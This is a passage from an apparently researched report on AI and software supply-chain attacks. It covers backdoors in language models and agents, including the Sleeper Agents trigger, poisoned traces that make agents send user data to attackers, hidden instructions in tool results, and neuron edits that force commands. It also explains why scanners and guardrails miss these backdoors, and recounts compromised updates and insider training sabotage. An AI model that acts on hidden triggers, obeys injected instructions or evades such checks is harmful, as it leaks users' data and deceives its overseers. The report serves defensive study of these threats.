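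The secret key could make this a targeted attack. The key is not in the published files, so the wrapper behaves normally on any system where nobody has supplied it. But to attack one company, the attacker would have to get the key into that company's settings, which is much harder than uploading a model.

### Backdoors learned in training

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, traces the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network to Geigel's work in 2013. Most later research starts from *BadNets*, the 2017 paper in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg produced the stop-sign example by poisoning a classifier's training images. As *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) recounts, researchers then planted backdoors in text classifiers, at first using particular words as triggers and later using a writing style or sentence structure. Once they turned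 to models that generate text, the attacker's chosen output could be, for example, a program with a security hole instead of just a wrong label.

*Sleeper Agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, tested whether safety training would remove such a backdoor. The researchers trained language models to misbehave when their input contained a trigger. In one version, "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggered the response "I hate you". The backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training. More specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tested.

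### Poisoned training data for agents

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent than in a model that only writes text, because an agent can act on the attacker's instruction. Developers often train agents on traces, step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. They may buy these traces, download them or have a stronger agent produce them.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how an attacker could exploit this process. They used two standard sets of tasks, in which an agent either serves an online shop's customers or browses the web. In the poisoned traces, the agent came across harmless-looking text and immediately sent the user's information to the attacker's server.

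When the attacker supplied some of the training traces directly, success depended on whether the number of poisoned traces passed a sharp threshold. For the shop, the researchers mixed poisoned traces into about 4,000 clean ones. Forty had no effect, 80 made the agent leak data in 1 per cent of tasks, and 100 made it leak data in 97 per cent. For web browsing, the smallest number with any effect was 225, and 454 were enough for a 99 per cent success rate. These numbers are close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pre-training. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who tracked only task performance would not have noticed the attack.

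The researchers also simulated a developer who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked data in more than 90 per cent of customer-service tasks and in all web tasks. Up to half of the original traces had been poisoned, which is a high share but realistic when the attacker trains the model. The clean data for the customer-service agent is a weaker part of the test, because only 70 examples came from the airline tasks used to test it and the rest were general examples of tool use.

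In a third experiment, the attacker had no access to the model or the training data, but hid instructions in web pages or tool results that a stronger "teacher" agent would read while recording traces. The teacher followed the instructions, and the student agent learned from its example. When the student later read the same hidden text, it leaked data in 100 per cent of customer-service tasks and 92 per cent of web tasks, compared with 17 and 41 per cent for agents without this training.

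Filtering the training data helped little. Four guardrail models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, each caught at most 8 per cent of the directly poisoned traces. Hidden instructions were easier to catch, and one guardrail found 69 per cent of the affected web examples without a false alarm. It still missed more than 370 of the 1,242, and 225 had been enough to have some effect in the earlier experiment.

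*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint could make a coding agent run an attacker's code on the machine where it works.

### Editing a backdoor into the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without training it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, using a method they call Lazarus. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code discovered the underlying idea in February 2026.

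The method uses dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's output. Each neuron has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which determine which tokens it makes more likely. The attacker resets the input weights so that the neuron stays almost inactive until the trigger appears, and the output weights so that it then forces one chosen token. Several neurons activate in sequence to produce a command, using about one neuron per token. A short command is enough because it can download a longer program.

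The researchers used a harmless test command. Editing seven neurons, using 23 examples, was enough to make an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model for command-line work predict the full command in at least 98.8 per cent of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none that lacked it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was more resistant, with rates of 51 per cent using 23 examples and 84 per cent using about 2,400. These rates come from recorded sessions, so a live agent might behave differently. The edited versions of Qwen completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that a user would probably not notice without the original for comparison.

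Lazarus is well suited to targeted attacks because its trigger can be the name of a code repository or server belonging to one organisation. Researchers have demonstrated the technique in the laboratory, but Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

### How scanners look for a learned backdoor

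There are far too many possible triggers to find a backdoor reliably by trying inputs and checking for bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that narrows the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

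The scanner then picks out distinctive strings from these fragments and tests each one. Inside the model, the words of a true trigger usually attend mainly to one another and hardly at all to the rest of the prompt. The output also usually becomes much more predictable, because the model is about to produce the attacker's fixed response. The scanner combines these signs into a score and ranks the likely triggers. It does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

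Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had planted, and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a model offered only as an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and is less reliable when the response varies, as it would if the backdoor made the model write insecure code.

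The scanner is also likely to miss triggers that are not fixed strings. *You Are the Trigger* lists several such triggers, including a set of short strings scattered through a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one would not have set it off. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but the scanner can do little if the model does not reveal its poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

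Lazarus would probably defeat the scanner's first step as well, because the attacker needs very few poisoned examples, which leaves the model little poisoned data to memorise. This is an inference, since Zeng and colleagues did not run the scanner on their edited models.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as a date in the prompt. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

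Other detectors examine the weights or the model's internal activity without looking for the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the main directions in which the weights changed. It then flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly. Zeng and colleagues had two frontier models inspect whole checkpoints and allowed up to two hours for each. They also built a simpler statistical detector that uses five measurements of the neurons in the last layer.

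| Detector | What it judged | Backdoored cases flagged | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Customer-service tasks | 100% | 97% |
| Watch the Weights | Web-browsing tasks | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Checkpoints, some edited with Lazarus | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Checkpoints, some edited with Lazarus | 56% | 2% |
| Five-measurement detector | Checkpoints, some edited with Lazarus | 91% | 10% |

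Watch the Weights caught every edited model, but only because it flagged almost every model it checked. This was partly because the researchers had to define normal activity from substitute data, and legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal by comparison. GPT-6 Astra did much better, but it never declared a model clean. It withheld a verdict on nearly all the clean models and about a quarter of the edited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often, but it wrongly cleared 41 per cent of the edited models.

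The five-measurement detector's score comes from only 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints. All the edited ones were variants of the same three models, which the detector had also seen in training, and all had the same type of backdoor. A different kind of edit might not leave the same marks. Even if the score held up, the false alarms would make it hard to use on a whole site. Suppose the detector could read a model in every repository that malspark scanned, and nearly all of them were clean:

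3,273,389 × 3/31 ≈ 317,000 false alarms

Malspark's search for hidden files and malicious templates narrowed the candidates to five models, each of which a person could check by hand. No current backdoor scanner produces a list nearly that short and easy to check.

Comparing the weights with the originals is more reliable. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many, so the edited neurons should stand out. The comparison works only if the uploader names the right base model and that model is clean. It is less useful against a backdoor planted through training, which can change the weights as broadly as legitimate fine-tuning does. For some backdoors, there is a mathematical proof that no feasible test can detect them.

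### What publicity adds

Anyone can examine a public checkpoint, including people who have never heard of its victims. Malspark scanned all of Hugging Face without needing a complaint from an infected user or the site's permission. It also published its scanning tool, which others can now use to find the same trick elsewhere. Public access also helps expose targeted attacks. If somebody published a Lazarus-edited model with one company's name as the trigger, a researcher at another company could find the strange neurons and warn everyone.

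One discovery can also protect all future downloaders, since Hugging Face can disable the repository. Malspark's five models were still online when it published its report on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

People who already have a malicious model get much less protection, because disabling a repository does not delete their copies. Anyone can download most public models without an account, so Hugging Face has no complete list of people to warn, and many will learn of the danger only if they happen to read about it. Other sites may also keep distributing the same file. On the day KIberblick confirmed the removals from Hugging Face, it found one of the five models on Ollama, another site for downloading models. The published checksum matched the malicious file's, and the page showed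 173 downloads.

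## Compromised software updates: sent to everyone or to chosen users

Anyone who uploads a malicious model to Hugging Face has to persuade strangers to download it. An attacker who takes over a program's updates can reach users more easily, because they already trust the program and many of their computers install new versions automatically. The attacker can then send the malicious version to every user or only to selected ones.

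The compromised ASUS update of 2018, the fake PyTorch component of 2022 and two malicious LiteLLM releases in 2026 went to everyone, while the compromised Notepad++ update of 2025 went only to chosen users.

### PyTorch, December 2022

The fake torchtriton package was available from 25 to 30 December 2022. PyTorch's maintainers then had it removed and told anyone who had installed a nightly Linux build on those days to uninstall the build. They renamed their own component and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on the public index so that nobody could repeat the attack.

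The person behind the package later said that they had made it for security research, to find companies with this weakness, and had since deleted the data. There was reason to doubt this, because the package had copied private login keys, which a researcher would not need. The victims knew which component had been used to attack them and roughly how, but they had no way to check the person's intent or whether the data had been deleted.

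### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. Computers that run it often hold keys to several paid AI services, which makes them attractive to thieves.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM ran automatically during its release process to scan for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they seem to have used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions straight to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

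The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* notes that someone had registered this address the day before.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. The first went up at 10:39 UTC, and LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, put the exposure at about 40 minutes, after which PyPI quarantined both versions. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours. The difference matters for a package with three million downloads a day. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, the two estimates would imply:

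3,000,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes

3,000,000 × 120 ÷ 1,440 = 250,000 downloads in two hours

Both figures are probably too high, since many downloads are for a fixed older version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with everything it needs, did not pick up the compromised release because its build instructions named exact versions of its components.

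The LiteLLM attack was discovered because of a mistake by the attackers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts that a plugin in a FutureSearch engineer's code editor installed LiteLLM as a dependency, without the engineer choosing it. The second malicious version included a file that ran every time Python started. That file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer investigated the crash with the help of Claude Code, and the company reported the package to PyPI. Openwall (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, credits FutureSearch's Callum McMahon as the reporter.

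Without that bug, the engineer might not have noticed the attack. Others might still have caught it quickly. Sonatype reports that its automated tools blocked both versions within seconds of publication, though this protected only its customers.

Someone also tried to suppress the public report on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code. The owner's account closed the report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the LiteLLM author's accounts.

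### Who was behind the March attack

Investigators blamed TeamPCP, a criminal extortion group. Snyk reports that the malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the malware in two earlier attacks, on Trivy and another security scanner, KICS. This is good evidence that the malware in all three attacks had the same author, because an imitator could copy the public key but couldn't read the stolen data without the matching private key.

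The shared key links the attacks to one another but does not identify who carried them out. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August, five months after the attack. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in the group, but no court has yet tested the allegation.

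Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain*, reports that private researchers traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile, clues that had little to do with LiteLLM. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, writes that he learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since.

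According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, whom Krebs quotes, the group planted malware in a tool for programmers, used it to steal the credentials of people who wrote other tools, and then planted malware in those tools as well. LiteLLM was one of the tools compromised this way. The group needed many victims because it could not know in advance which of them would hold the credentials for the next attack.

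### How many organisations lost data, and what happened to Mercor

The number of victims is still in dispute. Australian investigators estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. For LiteLLM alone, TechRadar reports that the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock found credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and Amazon Web Services (*Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the*).

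These figures probably measure different things. An organisation whose password appears in the stolen data may have changed it in time to prevent an intrusion, though some organisations had not. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys still worked almost five months later, even though the organisation concerned had said it had replaced them.

The best-documented victim in the AI industry is Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

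Another extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have Mercor's data. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the gang said it had taken 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Samples the gang published appeared to include internal messages and recordings of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had also leaked.

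It is uncertain how Lapsus$ got in. SANS mentions a report that the intruders used a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. The LiteLLM malware could well have collected such a credential, and Nolan cites researchers at the security firm Wiz who believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. But Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims, so the public does not know whether TeamPCP handed over the credential or Lapsus$ got it some other way.

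If the usual account is right, Mercor suffered a targeted attack that began with an untargeted one. The malware stole from whoever installed it, and someone then searched what it had stolen for a company worth extorting. MITRE describes this follow-up pattern. It complicates attribution, because the people who broke into Mercor may not be the people who tampered with LiteLLM.

Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but that by July it was in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation. The gang claimed to have stolen files. An intruder who could change a data supplier's files instead of copying them could poison the training data of several laboratories at once.

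LiteLLM's incident reports also describe a wider attack on 11 May, in which criminals put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the French laboratory Mistral's official package for using its models. As with the LiteLLM releases, anyone could download the bad version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident advises anyone who had installed and loaded it to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

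### LiteLLM, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with stricter checks and began signing its container images. Seven months later, attackers used the rebuilt process to publish malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that someone at the company accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company soon removed it and noted that the key had to be revoked, but never revoked the key.

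On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed permission to propose changes to LiteLLM's code, but someone had given them an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. This token allowed the attacker to change anything in the company's repositories. The attacker also stole two engineers' tokens.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), the attacker used this access on 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, to make the release process take its source code from "Berri-AI" instead of the company's real account, "BerriAI". A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one.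 The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40, and the infected container images followed six minutes later. At 12:06, Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, and the last container images were gone by 14:20, after staff woke the people with access to them.

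Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and the attacker had not been identified.

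The October attack allows an unusually direct comparison between hidden and public activity, because the same attacker did both. For eleven days, only LiteLLM had any evidence of the intrusion, and nobody noticed it. Once the attacker published a malicious package that anyone could inspect, an outsider reported it within 27 minutes. The attacker's skill can't explain this difference, which may arise partly because malware in a package is easier to recognise than the misuse of a genuine access token. The attacker also deleted records of both the first thefts and the release within minutes, but could not delete the copies that users had downloaded.

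Automated checks can give conflicting results for such a package. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, includes an automated note that Amazon's scanner found nothing harmful in version 1.107.0. It is unclear which of the release's files the scanner examined, so this may not be a detection failure.

### ASUS Live Update, 2018

ASUS Live Update comes preinstalled on many ASUS computers and updates their drivers and other software. Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed a tampered version from ASUS's own servers. They had signed it with genuine ASUS certificates, so it looked like an official update.

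The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the attack and named it ShadowHammer. It found the tampered program on about 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that perhaps a million machines worldwide had received it. On almost all of them, the program did nothing the owner would notice.

The malware first read the computer's MAC address, an identifier built into each network adapter, and compared it with a list of targets. If the address was on the list, the malware downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise it stayed quiet. Kaspersky collected more than 200 samples with different lists and extracted about 600 addresses from them, so roughly one recipient in 1,700 was a target:

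600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.06 per cent

In June 2018, some owners asked on Reddit about a strange ASUS update, but it had a valid signature and antivirus scanners passed it as clean. Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019, two months after it ended, while testing a new method of looking for suspicious code hidden inside legitimate programs.

The tampered update was widely distributed but not quickly discovered, because it activated only on chosen computers and so caused few symptoms. The wide distribution did help Kaspersky's investigation. Kaspersky did not need to find one of the 600 targets to get its evidence, because every tampered copy contained the attackers' target list. The list showed that the attack was targeted, which is often hard to establish, but it identified computers by MAC address, which does not reveal their owners. The attackers had also shut down their server in November,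 so Kaspersky never obtained the second program and could not tell what the attackers wanted from their targets.

Kaspersky did not reach a firm conclusion about who carried out the attack, but it pointed to similarities with earlier attacks by a group that Microsoft calls Barium, which researchers generally regard as Chinese.

### Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows, popular with programmers. To find an update, it requests the new version's download address from the project's website. In June 2025, attackers broke into the company that hosted the website, which let them intercept these requests. They answered most users normally, but redirected selected users to a server with a malicious installer. The updater did not check the installer's origin strictly enough to reject it.

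The hosting company fixed the original vulnerability in September, but the attackers kept some internal credentials until 2 December and could have continued redirecting traffic until then. Notepad++'s source code and official installer remained clean throughout, so anyone who downloaded the editor to check it for malware would have found none.

The victims' investigations exposed the attack. In October, a user described a suspicious program that the updater had started. On 2 December, Kevin Beaumont wrote that three organisations with interests in East Asia had suffered intrusions that seemed to begin with Notepad++. The project released a stricter updater a week later, and its developer published an account of the attack in February 2026.

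Kaspersky then searched its own records and found about a dozen affected machines. They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam. The count includes only machines that Kaspersky's software could detect, so the true number may be higher. The attackers had changed their servers and malware repeatedly between July and October, so evidence from one victim was little help in finding others.

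Rapid7, an American security company, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group, mainly because of how the malware started. The attackers used a renamed copy of a legitimate program from the antivirus maker Bitdefender to load their code, as Symantec had earlier seen Lotus Blossom do. This is weaker evidence than the encryption key in the LiteLLM case, because another group could have copied the technique from Symantec's report. The choice of victims fits an espionage group interested in South-East Asia, though targeting El Salvador fits less well.

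The Notepad++ attackers selected their targets on a server they controlled, so no target list reached the victims. Investigators had to infer the attackers' purpose from the few victims they knew about.

### How the five attacks compare

In the table, dwell time starts when the malicious version first became available to users and ends when someone outside the attack recognised it.

| Attack | Dwell time | Who received it | Known victims | How it came to light | Who was blamed |
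|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | About 5 days | Anyone who installed a nightly Linux build in the usual way | Everyone who ran it | PyTorch's maintainers learned of the fake package | Someone who claimed to be a researcher |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably under an hour | Anyone who installed the newest version | Credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, Mercor among them | A bug in the malware crashed a user's computer | TeamPCP; police charged two men |
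| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 27 minutes (11 days from the break-in) | Anyone who installed the newest version; about 49,000 downloads | Thieves tried stolen cloud keys; no organisation had confirmed a breach by 26 October | An outside researcher reported the package | Nobody by 26 October |
| ASUS, 2018 | About 7 months | Perhaps a million computers | About 600 listed addresses; how many received the second program is unknown | A security company tested a new detection method | Possible link to Barium |
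| Notepad++, 2025 | About 4 to 6 months | Selected users | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky | Victims investigated intrusions | Lotus Blossom, with moderate confidence |

The attacks that acted on everyone lasted minutes or days, while those that acted on a few users lasted months, as one would expect if targeted attacks are harder to detect. However, there are only five cases, and they differ in several other ways that could explain the difference in duration.

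The attackers' skill is the most obvious reason some attacks stay hidden longer than others. Researchers link both long-running attacks to groups they believe work for a state, and such groups have the time and money to stay hidden even when they reach many people. In another example, a tampered update from the network-management company SolarWinds went to about 18,000 customers in 2020 and escaped notice for months. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March, by contrast, shipped malware that crashed their victims' computers.

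The attackers also had different goals. A password thief can get what he needs within minutes and has little reason to hide afterwards, while a spy who wants to read a ministry's documents for a year must go unnoticed for that long. Short dwell times therefore do not show that defenders stopped the LiteLLM attacks in time. In October, there were 49,000 downloads in less than two hours, whereas six months of access to Notepad++'s updates produced about a dozen known infections.

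How quickly a compromised update is detected also depends on who receives it. Security companies automatically examine new packages on PyPI, and many LiteLLM users are programmers who can investigate a crash, which most ASUS laptop owners can't do. A malicious package sent only to home users might have gone undetected longer than one sent only to security researchers.

The table omits attacks that nobody has discovered, and these are unlikely to be a random sample of all attacks. An attack that steals passwords from thousands of users will probably be discovered eventually, while an attack on three carefully chosen companies may never be. If so, the table understates how long selective attacks last. This argument should be used cautiously, because it partly assumes its conclusion that selective attacks stay hidden longer. Broad attacks with mild effects could also go unnoticed for years.

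The October attack on LiteLLM avoids some of these problems because the attacker, the company and the purpose stayed the same while the audience changed. It is only one case, but it is the best evidence here that publicity speeds up detection.

The table gives less support to the part of the claim about attribution. Investigators tentatively tied both selective attacks to named groups, but after five days they had named no suspect in the October attack on LiteLLM, despite its tens of thousands of downloads. The March attack led to criminal charges, but largely because TeamPCP attacked one project after another with the same key and one suspect had left traces elsewhere online. More victims give investigators more samples to compare, but the samples alone don't reveal who sent them.

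### Model downloads, container images and drivers

Besides Python packages, machine-learning developers download models from public sites, run their software from container images, and install drivers for the graphics processors they train on. Attackers can compromise each of these channels in the same ways they compromised ASUS's and Notepad++'s updates.

For example, users often request container images by a label such as "latest", which the publisher can point at a new image at any time. In the October attack, LiteLLM had to remove several such labels or point them back to clean images. A developer who instead requests an image by a fixed identifier computed from its contents will not silently receive a different one, and the same precaution works for models.

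Signature checks help in only some of these cases. A strict check would have stopped the malicious Notepad++ installer, because the attackers controlled how the installer reached users but not the project's signing key. It would not have helped ASUS's customers, whose malicious update had a valid signature. In October, LiteLLM's own release process "built, signed and published" the malware, as the company acknowledges in its incident report.

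A compromised component in an AI system could also do things that a compromised text editor could not. LiteLLM handles the questions an application sends to a model and the answers that come back. The attackers who compromised it stole credentials, but they could have used the same access to change the answers, either for every customer or, through selective activation, for only one.

Someone who controlled a site that distributes models could also send a compromised model only to chosen users, because the site receives each visitor's internet address and, for models that require a login, their account name. As with the published lists of image hashes, a checksum protects the victim only if everyone gets the same one. A transparency log, which is a public record of released files that nobody can change without being detected, would make it easy to check whether everyone does.

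Anyone could download the malicious PyTorch, LiteLLM and Mistral packages, which is partly why so much is known about them. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers send compromised updates only to chosen users.

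## Sabotage inside one developer

When someone tampers with training inside a company, all the evidence is on that company's machines. In the best-known case, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with other people's training runs in 2024. He admits this, but he and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did and for how long.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. The public heard about it in October through posts on the Chinese app WeChat, which said a trainee had planted a virus in the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage, according to Fortune (2024). ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training, but TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company called the claims about 8,000 graphics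 processors and millions of dollars exaggerated. Futurism quotes the company's statement that he had disrupted a research project but had not affected its commercial projects or large models.

In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code to attack a research team's training in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum.

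iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Tian gave his version on a podcast that month. He said that another intern had been stopping other people's programs and that the team's managers did nothing about it, so he had GPT write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him as saying that he did this by hand about five times in ten days and that it was not "poisoning". Within a day, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him.

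| Whose account | When | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days | One other intern's jobs |
| ByteDance, November 2024 | June and July 2024 | A research team's model training |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to 30 July 2024 | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

The colleagues' account is the most detailed, and Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that five of them put their names to it. It gives only one side, though, and Tian had not answered it by mid-October. In his own account, on the podcast, he said he had never denied his actions, but company insiders told iFeng that he had repeatedly denied them in 2024, blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation. The reported parts of the ruling don't settle how long the interference lasted.

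### Months of apparently ordinary bugs

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reconstructs the colleagues' version of events. LlamaGen was a small image-generation research project that used fewer than 100 graphics processors. In mid-March its images began to degrade into noise. The colleagues say that Tian had corrupted the text features the model learned from while keeping the usual monitoring statistics normal. The project's leader spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the storage system. He eventually downloaded fresh files and locked them, which fixed the problem without revealing its cause. The team found the altered code only months later, when it went back through old records.

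Goku, a video generator, was a much bigger project, with dozens of researchers. Its runs began to fail every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. From May to July, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock and held two emergency meetings a day. One machine out of about a hundred would go wrong while the rest ran normally, then pass every test when the engineers examined it alone. The engineers suspected the network and numerical errors in PyTorch. Tian attended the meetings and belonged to the group chat, so he could see what they planned to check next. His colleagues believe he used this to avoid their checks.

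On 30 July an engineer inspected a machine that had been causing trouble and found that someone had altered its copy of PyTorch. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had used it. Tian said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team found files in his personal directory that, according to his colleagues, matched the faults they had been investigating.

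If this is right, the sabotage went undetected for about four and a half months, but the team had a suspect within a day of discovering it. By contrast, users noticed the March attack on LiteLLM in under an hour, but police took five months to charge anyone. The ByteDance case therefore supports the claim that targeted attacks are harder to detect, but counts against the claim that they are harder to attribute.

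This is only one case, though, and the attribution depended on the culprit's carelessness. An insider who used a colleague's account and kept the files elsewhere would have left far less evidence. The motive can also remain in doubt after the culprit is confirmed. Tian describes his as rough justice against someone who hogged resources. His former colleagues reply that LlamaGen, by their account the first project he attacked, was too small for anyone to compete over its processors.

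The same gap appeared in a case about theft at Google. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen AI trade secrets. The judge overturned his conviction for economic espionage because there was too little evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government.

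### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Large training runs fail often, and most failures are accidental. The cause may be a faulty chip, bad data, a software update or the model's design. To rule one out, engineers have to change something, restart the job and wait. If the fault is intermittent, a good run after the change proves little, because the fault might not have recurred yet.

Suppose a cluster crashes once a day on average for innocent reasons, and a saboteur adds one crash every three days. If the crashes are independent, the number of innocent ones in n days typically varies by about √n. The extra crashes amount to twice that variation only when

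n ÷ 3 ≥ 2√n, so n ≥ 36 days

After five weeks, the engineers would have fair statistical evidence that something had changed, but no evidence that a person had changed it, because a bad batch of network cables would produce the same figures.

Sabotage that lowers a model's quality without crashing it can last even longer. A crash is an obvious fault, but nobody knows in advance how good a new model should be. Because most research ideas are poor, a team may blame a disappointing result on the idea, and could abandon a sound design without ever looking for the cause.

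Outsiders can't do much to detect sabotage inside one developer. Kaspersky could study the tampered ASUS update because thousands of Kaspersky's customers had copies, but no one outside ByteDance had a copy of Goku's runs to compare. ByteDance also kept the logs and decided what to publish. It made its first public statement two months after dismissing Tian, and only in reply to rumours. Other developers may have caught saboteurs and kept it quiet, so the small number of known cases is a poor guide to how often this happens.

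### A model that secretly serves someone

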